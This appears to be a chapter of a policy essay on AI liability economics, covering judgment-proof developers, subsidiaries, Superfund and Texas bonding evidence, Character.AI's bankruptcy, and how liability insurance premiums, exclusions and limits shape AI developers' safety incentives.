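Extra damages for a catastrophe would have little effect on a developer that couldn't pay even ordinary damages. If a court orders a company with $200 million to pay $1 billion, the victims will get at most $200 million, and the company can foresee this when it sets its safety budget.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages, though some lawyers use the term only for defendants with nothing. By Shavell's definition, a large company can be judgment-proof if the accident is big enough.

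### A developer with limited assets

In the standard model, a developer under strict liability chooses the spending x that minimizes x + p(x)h. If its assets are A, it can't lose more than A, so it minimizes x + p(x)·min(h, A), where min(h, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The table applies this to the same four options as before, for an accident that would cause $1 billion of harm. The last four columns give the developer's own expected cost.

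| Spending on precaution | Chance of an accident | Assets of $200m | Assets of $600m | Assets of $800m | Assets of $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $4m | $12m | $16m | $20m |
| $5m | 1% | $7m | $11m | $13m | $15m |
| $10m | 0.3% | $10.6m | $11.8m | $12.4m | $13m |
| $20m | 0.1% | $20.2m | $20.6m | $20.8m | $21m |

With $200 million in assets, the developer does best by spending nothing on precaution. The first $5 million of precaution lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, so it pays for itself only if the developer has more than $500 million in assets, 1% of which is $5 million. The next $5 million lowers the chance by another 0.7 points, so the developer needs about $714 million before it will spend the efficient $10 million.

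A developer with $800 million therefore takes efficient care, even though an accident would leave its victims $200 million short. Liability can give a company enough incentive to take care even when the company couldn't compensate its victims in full.

These cutoffs are the same as for a developer that pays for 50% or 71% of the harm because some victims never sue. But failed claims can weaken the incentive to prevent accidents of any size, while limited assets weaken it only for accidents that cost more than the developer can pay. Suppose a developer has $400 million and is considering two precautions, each costing $3 million. One removes a 1% chance of a $400 million accident and so prevents $4 million of expected harm. The other removes a 0.5% chance of a $4 billion accident and prevents $20 million. The developer pays for the first, because it would owe the full $400 million. It skips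 the second, which prevents five times as much expected harm, because that precaution would save the developer only $2 million.

Negligence again gives a developer with limited assets slightly more incentive to take care than strict liability does. If the court sets reasonable care at $10 million, the developer meets the standard once it has $500 million in assets, because being careless would then cost it at least as much. With $600 million, it would spend $10 million on care under negligence but only $5 million under strict liability. Below $500 million, it spends nothing under either rule. Shavell proves that, in general, negligence begins to produce efficient care at a level of wealth below the harm, where strict liability still produces too little.

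Limited assets also distort the decision whether to release a model. Shavell's example is an electric company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm. In the table, a developer with $200 million would go ahead with a release that earned $5 million before any spending on safety. It would take no precautions, expect to pay $4 million in damages and keep $1 million. Strangers would suffer $20 million of expected harm and recover only a fifth of it. A developer able to pay in full would cancel the release, because it would cost at least $13 million.

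The same developer has little reason to insure itself voluntarily. If an insurer checked its precautions and charged a fair price for $1 billion of cover, the developer would pay $10 million for safety and a $3 million premium. Going without both would cost it $4 million. Most of the protection it would buy is for other people. Shavell calculates that a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of liability cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would not have had to bear without insurance. This is one argument for making liability insurance compulsory.

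### Safety spending that comes out of the victims' share

Shavell assumes that taking care takes effort, such as a driver's concentration, but doesn't reduce the injurer's assets. For AI developers, care mostly costs money, and the economist Randolph Beard showed in 1990 that this can change the result. If a developer with assets A spends x on safety and an accident still bankrupts it, the victims can collect only A − x. The owners would have lost that x in the bankruptcy anyway, so the victims have in effect paid for the precaution. The developer's expected cost becomes x + p(x)(A − x), where p(x) is the probability of an accident.

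This hardly matters for rare accidents. In the example, it moves the lower cutoff from $500 million to about $495 million and the upper one from $714 million to about $717 million.

The effect can be large if an accident is likely. Suppose a developer has $100 million and a model with a 60% chance of doing $120 million of harm. The developer can reduce that chance to 30% by spending $40 million. This precaution prevents $36 million of expected harm, so it isn't worth its price. But if the developer does nothing, it expects to lose 60% of $100 million, or $60 million. If it takes the precaution, it loses $40 million for certain and has a 30% chance of losing the other $60 million, for an expected loss of $58 million. It therefore takes the precaution and spends too much on safety.

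MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that when care costs money, a judgment-proof company takes more care under strict liability than under negligence, which reverses Shavell's ranking. One explanation is that under negligence, a company that meets the standard of care owes its victims nothing after an accident, so victims bear none of the cost of its precautions. With the rare accident in the table, though, negligence still works better for a developer that has between about $505 million and $717 million. Most of the catastrophes people fear from AI are presumably closer to the 2% case than to the 60% case, so too little care is the more likely problem.

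### Putting the hazard in a small company

The legal limit on shareholders' losses lets people own small pieces of many businesses without watching over each one. The same limit usually protects a parent company from its subsidiaries' debts, but that justification is much weaker for a parent because it can easily watch over a business it owns.

A rich company can therefore choose to be judgment-proof. A developer with $5 billion and the four options in the table would spend $10 million on safety and expect to pay $3 million in damages. If it instead put the risky model in a subsidiary with $100 million, the subsidiary would spend nothing on safety and expect to lose $2 million. The group would be $11 million better off, while the expected harm to strangers would rise from $3 million to $20 million.

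Borrowing can have a similar effect, because a lender with a secured loan has first claim on a particular asset if the borrower fails. If a bank has a $4.5 billion secured loan on a data center worth $5 billion, only $500 million of the data center's value is left for accident victims. If the developer rents its computing power, it has no data center for them to claim.

A company can also hand its dangerous work to a small independent firm. In 1990 Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for signs of this in American industries whose workers faced long-term health hazards, at a time when liability for such hazards was growing. They found that many small firms had entered these industries, and estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

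That number is striking, but it is indirect evidence. Small firms may have multiplied in these industries for other reasons, such as regulations that were easier on small employers. A count of firms also doesn't measure how dangerous they were. A small specialist might handle a toxic chemical better than a large manufacturer that uses it only occasionally.

### Parent companies and toxic waste

A later study measured the pollution itself. Under Superfund, an American law passed in 1980, a company responsible for a toxic site must pay to clean it up, at an average cost of $43 million. If a subsidiary couldn't pay, some federal appeals courts made its parent company pay if the parent had controlled the subsidiary, or even if it merely could have. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected those tests and ruled that a parent had to pay as an operator only if it had directly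 operated the polluting plant.

The decision changed the law in some parts of the country but changed little in others, where appeals courts already took the narrower view. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to measure how parent companies' liability affects pollution. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of almost three plants each. They compared plants in the two kinds of region before and after the decision, controlling for changes that affected a whole parent company or a particular chemical in a given year, such as a new company-wide policy or a new use for a solvent.

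In the five years after the decision, plants whose parent companies had gained protection released about 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than they would have otherwise, judging by the plants whose parents had not.

Akey and Appel could also separate how much care plants took from how much they produced, which few studies of liability can do. They found no significant change in output or employment, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. Investment in cleaner production, such as modified equipment, fell by 15% to 17%. Changes in operating practices, such as better record-keeping, did not decline detectably.

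The details fit Shavell's theory well. A parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay, and the increase in pollution was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries. It was also concentrated in groups that were close to financial distress or already owed money for environmental damage. Investors seem to have understood that the case mattered to parent companies, because the shares of the most exposed ones gained about 1% more than otherwise expected around the time the Supreme Court heard it.

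The increase of 5% to 9% occurred while the subsidiaries still had their own assets to lose and environmental regulators to satisfy. The study measures the effect of reducing one layer of liability, so it doesn't show how much more the plants would have polluted with no liability.

Lenders can supply some of the pressure that owners lack. A 2008 court decision involving the company Apex Oil made it harder to escape certain cleanup duties through bankruptcy, so money spent on a cleanup could come out of what lenders would otherwise recover. According to *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022), interest rates on loans then rose relative to the market, bond prices fell, and affected firms that were close to bankruptcy polluted less. Higher interest could in theory have increased pollution by leaving owners with less to lose, but the lenders' pressure was evidently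 stronger.

Bankruptcies have left the public with large bills. Akey and Appel cite environmental claims of $4.8 billion against the chemical company Lyondell, $3.6 billion against the mining company Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura, another chemical company. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of what it claimed.

### Texas oil wells

An unplugged oil well can leak into groundwater for years after the company that drilled it is gone. In 2001 Texas began requiring nearly all oil and gas producers to back their cleanup duties with a bond or similar security. If a producer walked away, the company that had issued the bond would pay the state. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to study the effects of this requirement.

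Small producers had been best able to escape their liabilities through bankruptcy, so the theory predicts that they would change the most. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, reports that small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably after the requirement took effect, while those of large drillers showed no meaningful change. The large companies serve as a comparison group, because a change in oil prices or in the way the state inspected wells would probably have affected them too.

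Part of the improvement came from a change in which companies were drilling. Issuers charged more to producers with poor safety records or weak finances. The producers with the worst environmental records left the market, and other small producers cut back. Most of their production moved to larger companies with better records, and some high-cost production stopped. Boomhower thinks the social cost of those high-cost wells may have exceeded their benefit. The result matches Bramwell's test for the traction engine, because businesses that could not pay for the risk they created had to close.

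The bonds were small. An operator with up to ten wells could satisfy the rule with $25,000, and one with a hundred or more needed $250,000, which is usually much less than it costs to plug that many wells. The size of the response is therefore surprising, and suggests that the issuer's scrutiny mattered as well as the money. But low bonds also leave much of the plugging unfunded when many producers fail at once. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* describes a pandemic year in which 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in Texas, with many abandoned wells that taxpayers would probably have to plug.

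A simpler rule would bar companies with few assets from dangerous activities. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can keep out companies that ought to take part. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of harm but is so unlikely to have an accident that the expected harm is only $100,000. An owner willing to pay that $100,000 should be allowed to run the plant, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude any owner with less.

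Setting the minimum equal to the largest possible harm may also be unnecessary. In the four-option example, a developer with at least $714 million in assets takes efficient care under strict liability. A $1 billion minimum would exclude the developer with $800 million, even though that developer was already spending the right amount on safety.

### What AI developers could pay

Whether an AI developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Trout considers a bill of $20 billion, which he estimates is about the most any one company can insure against commercially. The largest individual policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators, seem to pay out a few billion dollars each, and some companies hold several.

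The diversified technology giants could pay $20 billion. When Trout checked in 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and yearly revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Their wealth comes mostly from businesses such as advertising, retail and cloud computing, so an AI accident would put at risk a great deal of money they made outside AI. That gives them a stronger incentive to prevent accidents than an equally skilled company with nothing else to lose, unless they put their riskiest models in thinly funded subsidiaries.

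Even a very large company is judgment-proof if the catastrophe is big enough. A company with $300 billion could pay for only 30% of the harm from a $1 trillion accident, the same share that a company with $300 million could pay after a $1 billion accident. In the four-option example, a developer in that position spends nothing on safety.

It is harder to say how much specialist laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, could pay. They own little that a court could easily sell. Trout notes that the assets of such companies are mostly intangible, such as algorithms and a brand, or consist of what their employees know. California doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so employees could take much of that knowledge elsewhere within weeks of a disaster.

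Trout's financial figures for these laboratories are well out of date. He put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion, and thought a sudden $20 billion bill might bankrupt it unless investors provided more money. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market. The company also disclosed that its insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is less than a thirteenth of the $20 billion bill Trout considered.

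Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities. These are worth most to a customer after a small accident. If a flaw in a model harmed thousands of customers at once, those claiming on their indemnities would have to share the developer's assets with each other and with anyone else it injured.

A laboratory's ability to pay may depend mainly on whether investors still expect it to make large profits after the accident. A laboratory with $15 billion in cash and shares worth $200 billion might suddenly owe $20 billion. If investors still expect those profits, it can sell new shares for the missing $5 billion and pay everyone. If the accident has driven away its customers and its best researchers, nobody will buy the shares, and victims will get 75 cents for each dollar they are owed.

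In the second case the victims are undercompensated, but the owners have lost $200 billion. So a laboratory can be judgment-proof, in that it cannot pay its victims in full, while its owners still have a strong reason to avoid the accident. The simple model misses this if A counts only the assets a company could sell today. Trout criticizes the model for leaving out future profits, the privileges a company might lose in bankruptcy, and goals other than money.

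He therefore considers judgment-proofness a smaller problem than the race for customers and other pressures on AI companies. That conclusion surprised him, because he had previously treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem, as Weil does. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times.

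The guess is plausible for a laboratory with a high valuation and eager investors. It may not hold in a downturn, because the plants that cut back on prevention in the pollution study belonged mostly to groups in financial trouble. If a laboratory's value falls from $200 billion to $2 billion because a competitor overtakes it, the laboratory has much less to lose from a $20 billion accident and may need to release its next model quickly to survive.

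The simple model probably works well for smaller start-ups. In 2025 Trout found that Imbue had yearly revenue of less than $10 million, Mistral about $30 million and Cohere about $100 million. A $1 billion judgment could have bankrupted any of them. Most of the thousands of companies that adapt someone else's model or run agents for customers are even smaller. If the retailer in the running example has $300,000, it gains almost nothing by limiting its agent's damage to half a million dollars instead of a million.

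The experience in Texas also suggests that if AI companies had to guarantee that they could pay, some of the worst start-ups might leave the market and their customers might move to larger developers. That would be good if the larger developers were safer, as the larger oil producers were, but nobody has yet shown that small AI companies have worse safety records than large ones. It would also leave the market more concentrated.

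### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

The companion chatbot company Character.AI is the first well-known AI developer to go bankrupt while facing lawsuits over deaths. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, when it raised $150 million in a round led by a16z, which has since argued for keeping developers' liability low. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license its technology. But when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, it estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026).

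Lawsuits played some part in Character.AI's bankruptcy. In court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

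Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It later cut costs by using cheaper chips and adapting other developers' open models, but by August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The lawsuits might also have put off new investors. Koebler points out that OpenAI and Anthropic also have enormous costs, but have repeatedly raised more money.

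At that rate of loss, assets of $50 million to $100 million would have lasted about six months to a year, even if the company could have turned all of them into cash. A lawsuit over a death can easily take longer than that to reach a jury. A company in this position has almost no financial reason to prevent an injury that would lead to a judgment two years later, because it doesn't expect to exist by then. It may still take precautions because its managers care about users or because regulators insist.

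Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a New York investment firm, won the chatbot platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney will pay another $20 million for a license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain of its legal claims. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives December 7 and 8 as the dates for the court hearing on whether to approve the sales.

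The platform therefore fetched about 3% of what investors had valued the whole company at three years earlier. The two bids total about $52 million, near the bottom of the company's own estimate of its debts. The administrative costs of the bankruptcy will also come out of that money, so there may well not be enough to pay everyone.

How injured people fare in a bankruptcy depends on when they made their claims. Megan Garcia and the other families agreed to settle nine months before the bankruptcy. The amounts are secret, and it isn't publicly known whether Character.AI had paid them in full by October. A family that was still owed money would normally have to wait for payment with the company's suppliers and other unsecured creditors.

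Anyone with a new claim is in a weaker position. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company, and Character.AI asked the court for an order restating that the halt applies worldwide. The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of existing claims as far as the law allows, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court approves the sale on those terms, the new owner can run the same chatbots without paying for injuries they caused before the sale, and victims would have to seek a share of the sale money.

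Suppose a bankrupt company has $30 million left for $60 million of unsecured claims after paying the bankruptcy's costs and any secured loans. A family with a valid $4 million claim would receive $2 million. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early court filings about how the company would treat the lawsuits against it.

Some potential claimants may never learn that they need to act. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, reports that the company did not believe it had to notify its current and past users individually, and said that even emailing them all would cost too much. It planned to post notices on its blog and app instead. Someone who had deleted the app after being harmed by it would be unlikely to see either notice.

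The users' conversations were among the things for sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes how forty-two state attorneys general moved to block the transfer of this data. The company replies that the buyer is taking over the platform to keep it running and will not receive the accounts or data of anyone under 18. The objections concern privacy and child safety, and upholding them would not by itself set aside any more money for people who were injured.

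Victims may do better if they can also sue a solvent company, as Garcia sued Google. The automatic halt to lawsuits generally protects only the bankrupt company, so a later claimant could still sue Google. But the claimant would have to persuade a court that Google was itself legally responsible for a chatbot another company ran. a16z proposes that each defendant should pay only for its own share of the fault. Under that rule, a claimant who won against Google would still have to collect Character.AI's share from whatever was left after the auction.

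## Insurance: when it restores the incentive and when it weakens it

If Character.AI had carried enough liability insurance, an insurer could have paid the people the company could no longer afford to pay. But a company that won't bear the loss from an accident has less reason to prevent it, which economists call moral hazard. Whether insurance makes a company more or less careful depends mostly on how the insurer sets the premium.

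### One policy at two prices

Suppose a developer has $400 million in assets and the same four options as before, and an accident would do $1 billion of harm. The developer is strictly liable, but without insurance it can't lose more than $400 million. The law then makes it buy $1 billion of cover from an insurer that charges a fair premium, equal to the insurer's expected payout. The last three columns give the developer's total expected cost, including precautions, premium and any damages it pays itself.

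| Spending on precaution | Chance of an accident | No insurance | Premium follows care | Flat premium of $20m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $8m | $20m | $20m |
| $5m | 1% | $9m | $15m | $25m |
| $10m | 0.3% | $11.2m | $13m | $30m |
| $20m | 0.1% | $20.4m | $21m | $40m |

Without insurance, the developer spends nothing on precaution. If the insurer can see what the developer does, it charges a premium of $20 million, $10 million, $3 million or $1 million, depending on how much precaution the developer takes. Each drop in the premium equals the expected harm that the added precaution prevents, so the developer spends $10 million on precaution, which is the efficient amount.

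If the insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, it has to charge both the same premium. Precautions then only add to the developer's costs, so it spends nothing on them. The insurer can foresee this and has to charge $20 million. The developer therefore pays $7 million more than it would if the insurer could check its work, which gives it a good reason to allow those checks.

The flat premium did not reduce this developer's care, because it was already taking none, and victims would now receive the full $1 billion. By contrast, an uninsured developer with $2 billion in assets would have to pay for the whole accident, so it would spend $10 million on preventing it. With full cover at a flat premium, it would spend nothing, and the chance of an accident would rise from 0.3% to 2%.

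Even a flat premium affects the decision whether to release a model. An uninsured developer would release any model that earned more than $8 million, even though the release does $20 million of expected harm to strangers. A $20 million premium stops it from releasing any model that earns less than that. These include worthwhile releases that earn between $13 million and $20 million, which would have gone ahead if the premium depended on how much care the developer took.

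Partial cover can be enough to restore the incentive. A developer considers both what it would lose itself and what its insurer would pay and charge it for in premiums. It spends the efficient amount on safety only if these add up to at least about $714 million. A developer with $400 million in assets therefore needs about $314 million of well-priced cover. With only $50 million of cover, the total is $450 million and the developer still spends nothing on safety.

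A small policy at a flat premium can weaken a developer's incentive to prevent accidents. With $50 million of cover, the developer no longer pays for a $40 million accident that it could have afforded and so had a reason to prevent. It would still lose everything in a $1 billion accident.

### What the insurer has to observe

Tying the premium to care is the most demanding of an insurer's tools, because the insurer has to estimate how much each precaution lowers the risk. The estimate doesn't have to be exact. If the premium falls by only part of the expected harm that a precaution prevents, the developer weighs only that part against the precaution's cost. By the same cutoffs as before, the developer still spends $10 million if the premium falls by at least about 71% of the expected harm prevented, and spends nothing if it falls by less than half.

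A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays itself, requires much less information because the insurer only has to measure the loss. But the policyholder must be able to pay it. If the premium were flat, the deductible would have to be about $714 million to make the developer spend the efficient amount, and this developer has only $400 million. A deductible works better combined with pricing. With a $300 million deductible, the premium needs to pass on only about 59% of the saving on the insured part of the loss.

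An insurer can also require particular safeguards and inspect them. If it required the $10 million of precautions, it could charge everyone a flat $3 million and get the same result as with a variable premium. To do this, it has to know which safeguards are worth their cost and whether the developer keeps them in place after the policy starts. Competition discourages it from requiring too much. Requiring $20 million of precautions would lower the premium by only $2 million, and a rival that required less would win the customer.

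An insurer spends less if it checks the developer's conduct only after an accident. It can then refuse to pay if the developer broke the terms of the policy, for example by switching off a safeguard it had promised to use. The threat of refusal deters only a developer with something to lose, and carrying it out hurts victims. If the insurer refuses to pay for the $1 billion accident, victims get only the developer's $400 million. Exclusions, which remove a whole kind of loss from a policy, have the same drawback, although the insurer has to establish only what caused the loss.

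Finally, an insurer can refuse to sell a policy. To do this, it only has to identify the worst applicants, which is easier than ranking all of them. The Texas oil bonds drove out the worst producers partly in this way. But refusal has little effect where a company can keep operating without insurance.

### Insurers as private regulators

Some legal scholars think that insurers with these tools can do much of what a government regulator does. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue (who now proposes enterprise liability for some AI) made this case in a 2012 article, *Outsourcing Regulation*. In a passage that Trout quotes, they say that an insurer, like a regulator, has to estimate harm and decide which safety measures are desirable and, like a court, has to verify losses and work out who caused them.

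Insurers have often promoted safety by enforcing private safety codes, inspecting their customers, paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter laws. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, starts with eighteenth-century Philadelphia, where fire insurers encouraged people to build in brick. Property insurers later paid for standards for electrical equipment, and car insurers funded crash ratings and campaigned for airbags.

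Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz disagreed in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). In Trout's summary of the critics' examples, insurers have failed to control moral hazard or coordinate with one another, and have underpriced policies to win customers. Some have helped policyholders avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

That last complaint arises because a liability insurer pays damages, which can be less than the harm done. Suppose an insurer can spend $1 million on testing that would prevent $4 million of harm. If only half of that harm would lead to payment, the testing would cut the insurer's payments by $2 million. If spending the same $1 million on lawyers would cut them by $3 million, it will hire the lawyers.

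The historical evidence doesn't settle whether insurance strengthens or weakens the incentive for safety. Trout credits insurers' inspectors and safety engineers with helping to halve workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after workers' compensation had made employers liable. But machinery and working methods also changed a great deal in those years, and Trout's figure isn't compared with injury rates at uninsured employers. Fishback did compare states in a study of coal mines, and found that deaths rose under workers' compensation. Insurers could hardly inspect remote underground rooms any better than the mine owners could.

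Insurers sometimes reduce harm, but people disagree about how often and under what conditions. In a 2025 article, Trout tries to state those conditions. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and could gain if governments took his advice. He says he finished the research before he joined and that the company didn't pay for it.

Trout argues that insurance can improve a company's incentives more if they were poor to begin with, as when the company couldn't pay for an accident, is racing competitors or is overconfident. He concludes that insurance can help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers. It can help less with small accidents and those that hurt customers, because buyers already push companies to prevent them. This fits the example above, in which a flat premium made the rich developer less careful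 but not the poor one.

Whether insurers achieve any of this depends on the policyholders, the type of risk, the type of insurer and how the insurance market works. A risk that changes quickly is harder to price. Under strict liability, insurers gain less from hiring lawyers and more from preventing accidents. Trout would like one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, to cover a few major developers for catastrophes, but he doesn't expect this to happen unless governments step in.

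A single insurer would have more reason to fund research that benefits every developer. In the earlier example, a $10 million research project would save each of four developers $5 million. An insurer that covered all four would save $20 million in claims, so it would pay for the research. If each developer had a different insurer, each insurer would save only $5 million and none would pay. A single insurer would have no competitor to keep its premiums down, but policyholders who own it would at least share in any profit.

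### What happened with cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff think the recent history of insurance against cyberattacks is the best guide to what AI insurers will do, and they find it discouraging. When insurers began to sell this cover, they knew little about how often attacks happened or what they cost. Companies seldom had to report anything except breaches of personal data, and most kept quiet about other attacks to protect their reputations. Early policies therefore covered little beyond data breaches. Insurers later built up their own records of claims, but attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

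Insurers usually judged a company's defenses with a long questionnaire. A company might truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and still have set it up badly. Insurers therefore based most premiums on the customer's revenue or industry. Two retailers with the same sales might well pay the same premium even if one spent $300,000 more on security. This is close to the flat premium in the table.

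Better inspections could have fixed this, but brokers and customers wanted a quick process, and an insurer that insisted on more thorough ones risked losing the sale. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked, partly because lawyers kept details about safeguards out of the records after an attack.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad for AI. Companies don't have to report many AI incidents, and a victim of malware may never learn that an AI model wrote it. Experts also agree on few safeguards beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are frequent and hard to hide, so insurers can learn from them.

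Trout answers that their account misses recent progress. Cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. They have also agreed to require some safeguards, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each device for signs of an attack. He points out that cyber insurance is profitable despite crude pricing. Even a premium based only on a company's size rises as the company does more, so it discourages excessive activity.

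His point about required safeguards is the strongest, because a requirement can raise the level of care even if taking more care doesn't lower the premium. Profits are much weaker evidence, since the insurer in the table that charges everyone $20 million covers its costs while its customers take no care. The argument about activity is sound but incomplete, because a premium that follows revenue will also rise for a developer whose sales grow because its model is safer.

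*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, largely accepts the skeptics' account. It describes a market that grew for twenty years and became a commercial success, although insurers never gained a reliable view of their customers' security. Both sides want AI insurers to have better information. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to collect it. Trout also wants companies to disclose more, but expects insurers to generate much of it themselves, because they can attack an AI system in a test far more cheaply than they could stress a nuclear plant.

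Such tests are good at finding common failures. If an agent wipes the wrong records once in 1,000 tasks, an insurer that runs 10,000 test tasks should see it happen about ten times. If another agent does so once in a million tasks, the same test has only about a 1% chance of showing a failure. The insurer could use its test results to price cover for the first agent, but would have to guess for the second.

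### Cover that nobody priced

Many businesses already have some insurance against AI accidents without having asked for it. Insurers wrote most general liability, professional and cyber policies without mentioning AI, so those policies cover an AI loss as they would any other. Lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" cover that insurers discovered in their older policies about twenty years ago (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). According to CSIS, a July 2026 report estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from such policies.

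*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC with contributors from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, suggests that insurers may underestimate AI risk. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is weak evidence at best.

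Silent cover creates about the worst incentives insurance can. The retailer in the running example pays the same premium whether or not its agent has to ask before deleting anything. It may also be unclear which policy applies. Insurers began excluding electronic data from general liability policies in the 2000s, so a claim over the clinic's records would more likely fall under the retailer's cyber or professional cover. Some of those policies cover the acts of a "user", and if that means an employee or contractor, the insurer may owe nothing when an agent goes wrong by itself.

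Since January 2026, insurers have had a simple way to end silent cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording most American general liability insurers build on, has published three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes what each one removes.

| Form | Losses from generative AI that the insurer no longer covers |
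|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

All three exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which CG 40 47 defines as a trained model able to create content or responses, including text, images and code. Lyons expects disputes over how broadly those words apply. If an engineer asks a chatbot for help with one part of a ladder and the ladder later collapses and injures someone, it isn't obvious whether the injury arose out of AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed a broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, the insurer might refuse to pay just because a victim's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint.

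CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that applied to state regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI from coverage, and cites a report in April that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers that get permission may not use it. AIG, one of the applicants, has said it has no current plans to apply the exclusion. In July, ISO confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

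An exclusion may make a business more careful. Suppose the retailer has $300,000, its agent has a 1% chance of destroying $1 million worth of the clinic's records, and restricting the agent's access would cost $500. With silent cover, the retailer would save nothing by restricting access, so it doesn't. With an exclusion, it faces a 1% chance of losing its $300,000, or $3,000 on average, so it pays the $500. But if the agent does wipe the records, the clinic can collect at most $300,000. A policy whose premium depended on how careful the retailer was would give it the same reason to restrict access and would pay the clinic in full.

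### Dedicated policies, and what their limits allow

A few insurers now sell policies written for AI. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered one that pays if a system performs below an agreed level. Armilla covers errors, hallucinations and breaches of regulation, up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers cover of up to $50 million. A policy from Testudo, launched in January 2026, covers lawsuits over generative AI, and in June the insurer CFC added AI cover to seven of its existing products. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy covers only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not those that merely use a service such as ChatGPT.

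CSIS, which lists these products, considers them too small to do much for the companies with the largest exposures. A premium can fall by no more than the insurer expects to save on claims. With a $50 million limit, the four-option developer's efficient precautions would lower the insurer's expected payout from $1 million to $150,000. The premium would therefore fall by at most $850,000, which is too little to justify spending $10 million on safety. For a small deployer whose worst accident would cost $5 million, the same policy could cover the whole loss, and the premium could reflect the full risk.

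Insurers have a good reason to keep limits low. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims in the same week. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with a limit of $25 million each. If every policyholder has an independent 1% chance of a full loss, the insurer should expect to pay about ten claims, or $250 million in total. If a flaw in one widely used model causes a full loss for every policyholder, the insurer owes $25 billion.

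For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at the company supplying the model. This protects insurers from ruin, but deployers' policies then wouldn't cover the accidents that a frontier developer is best able to prevent.

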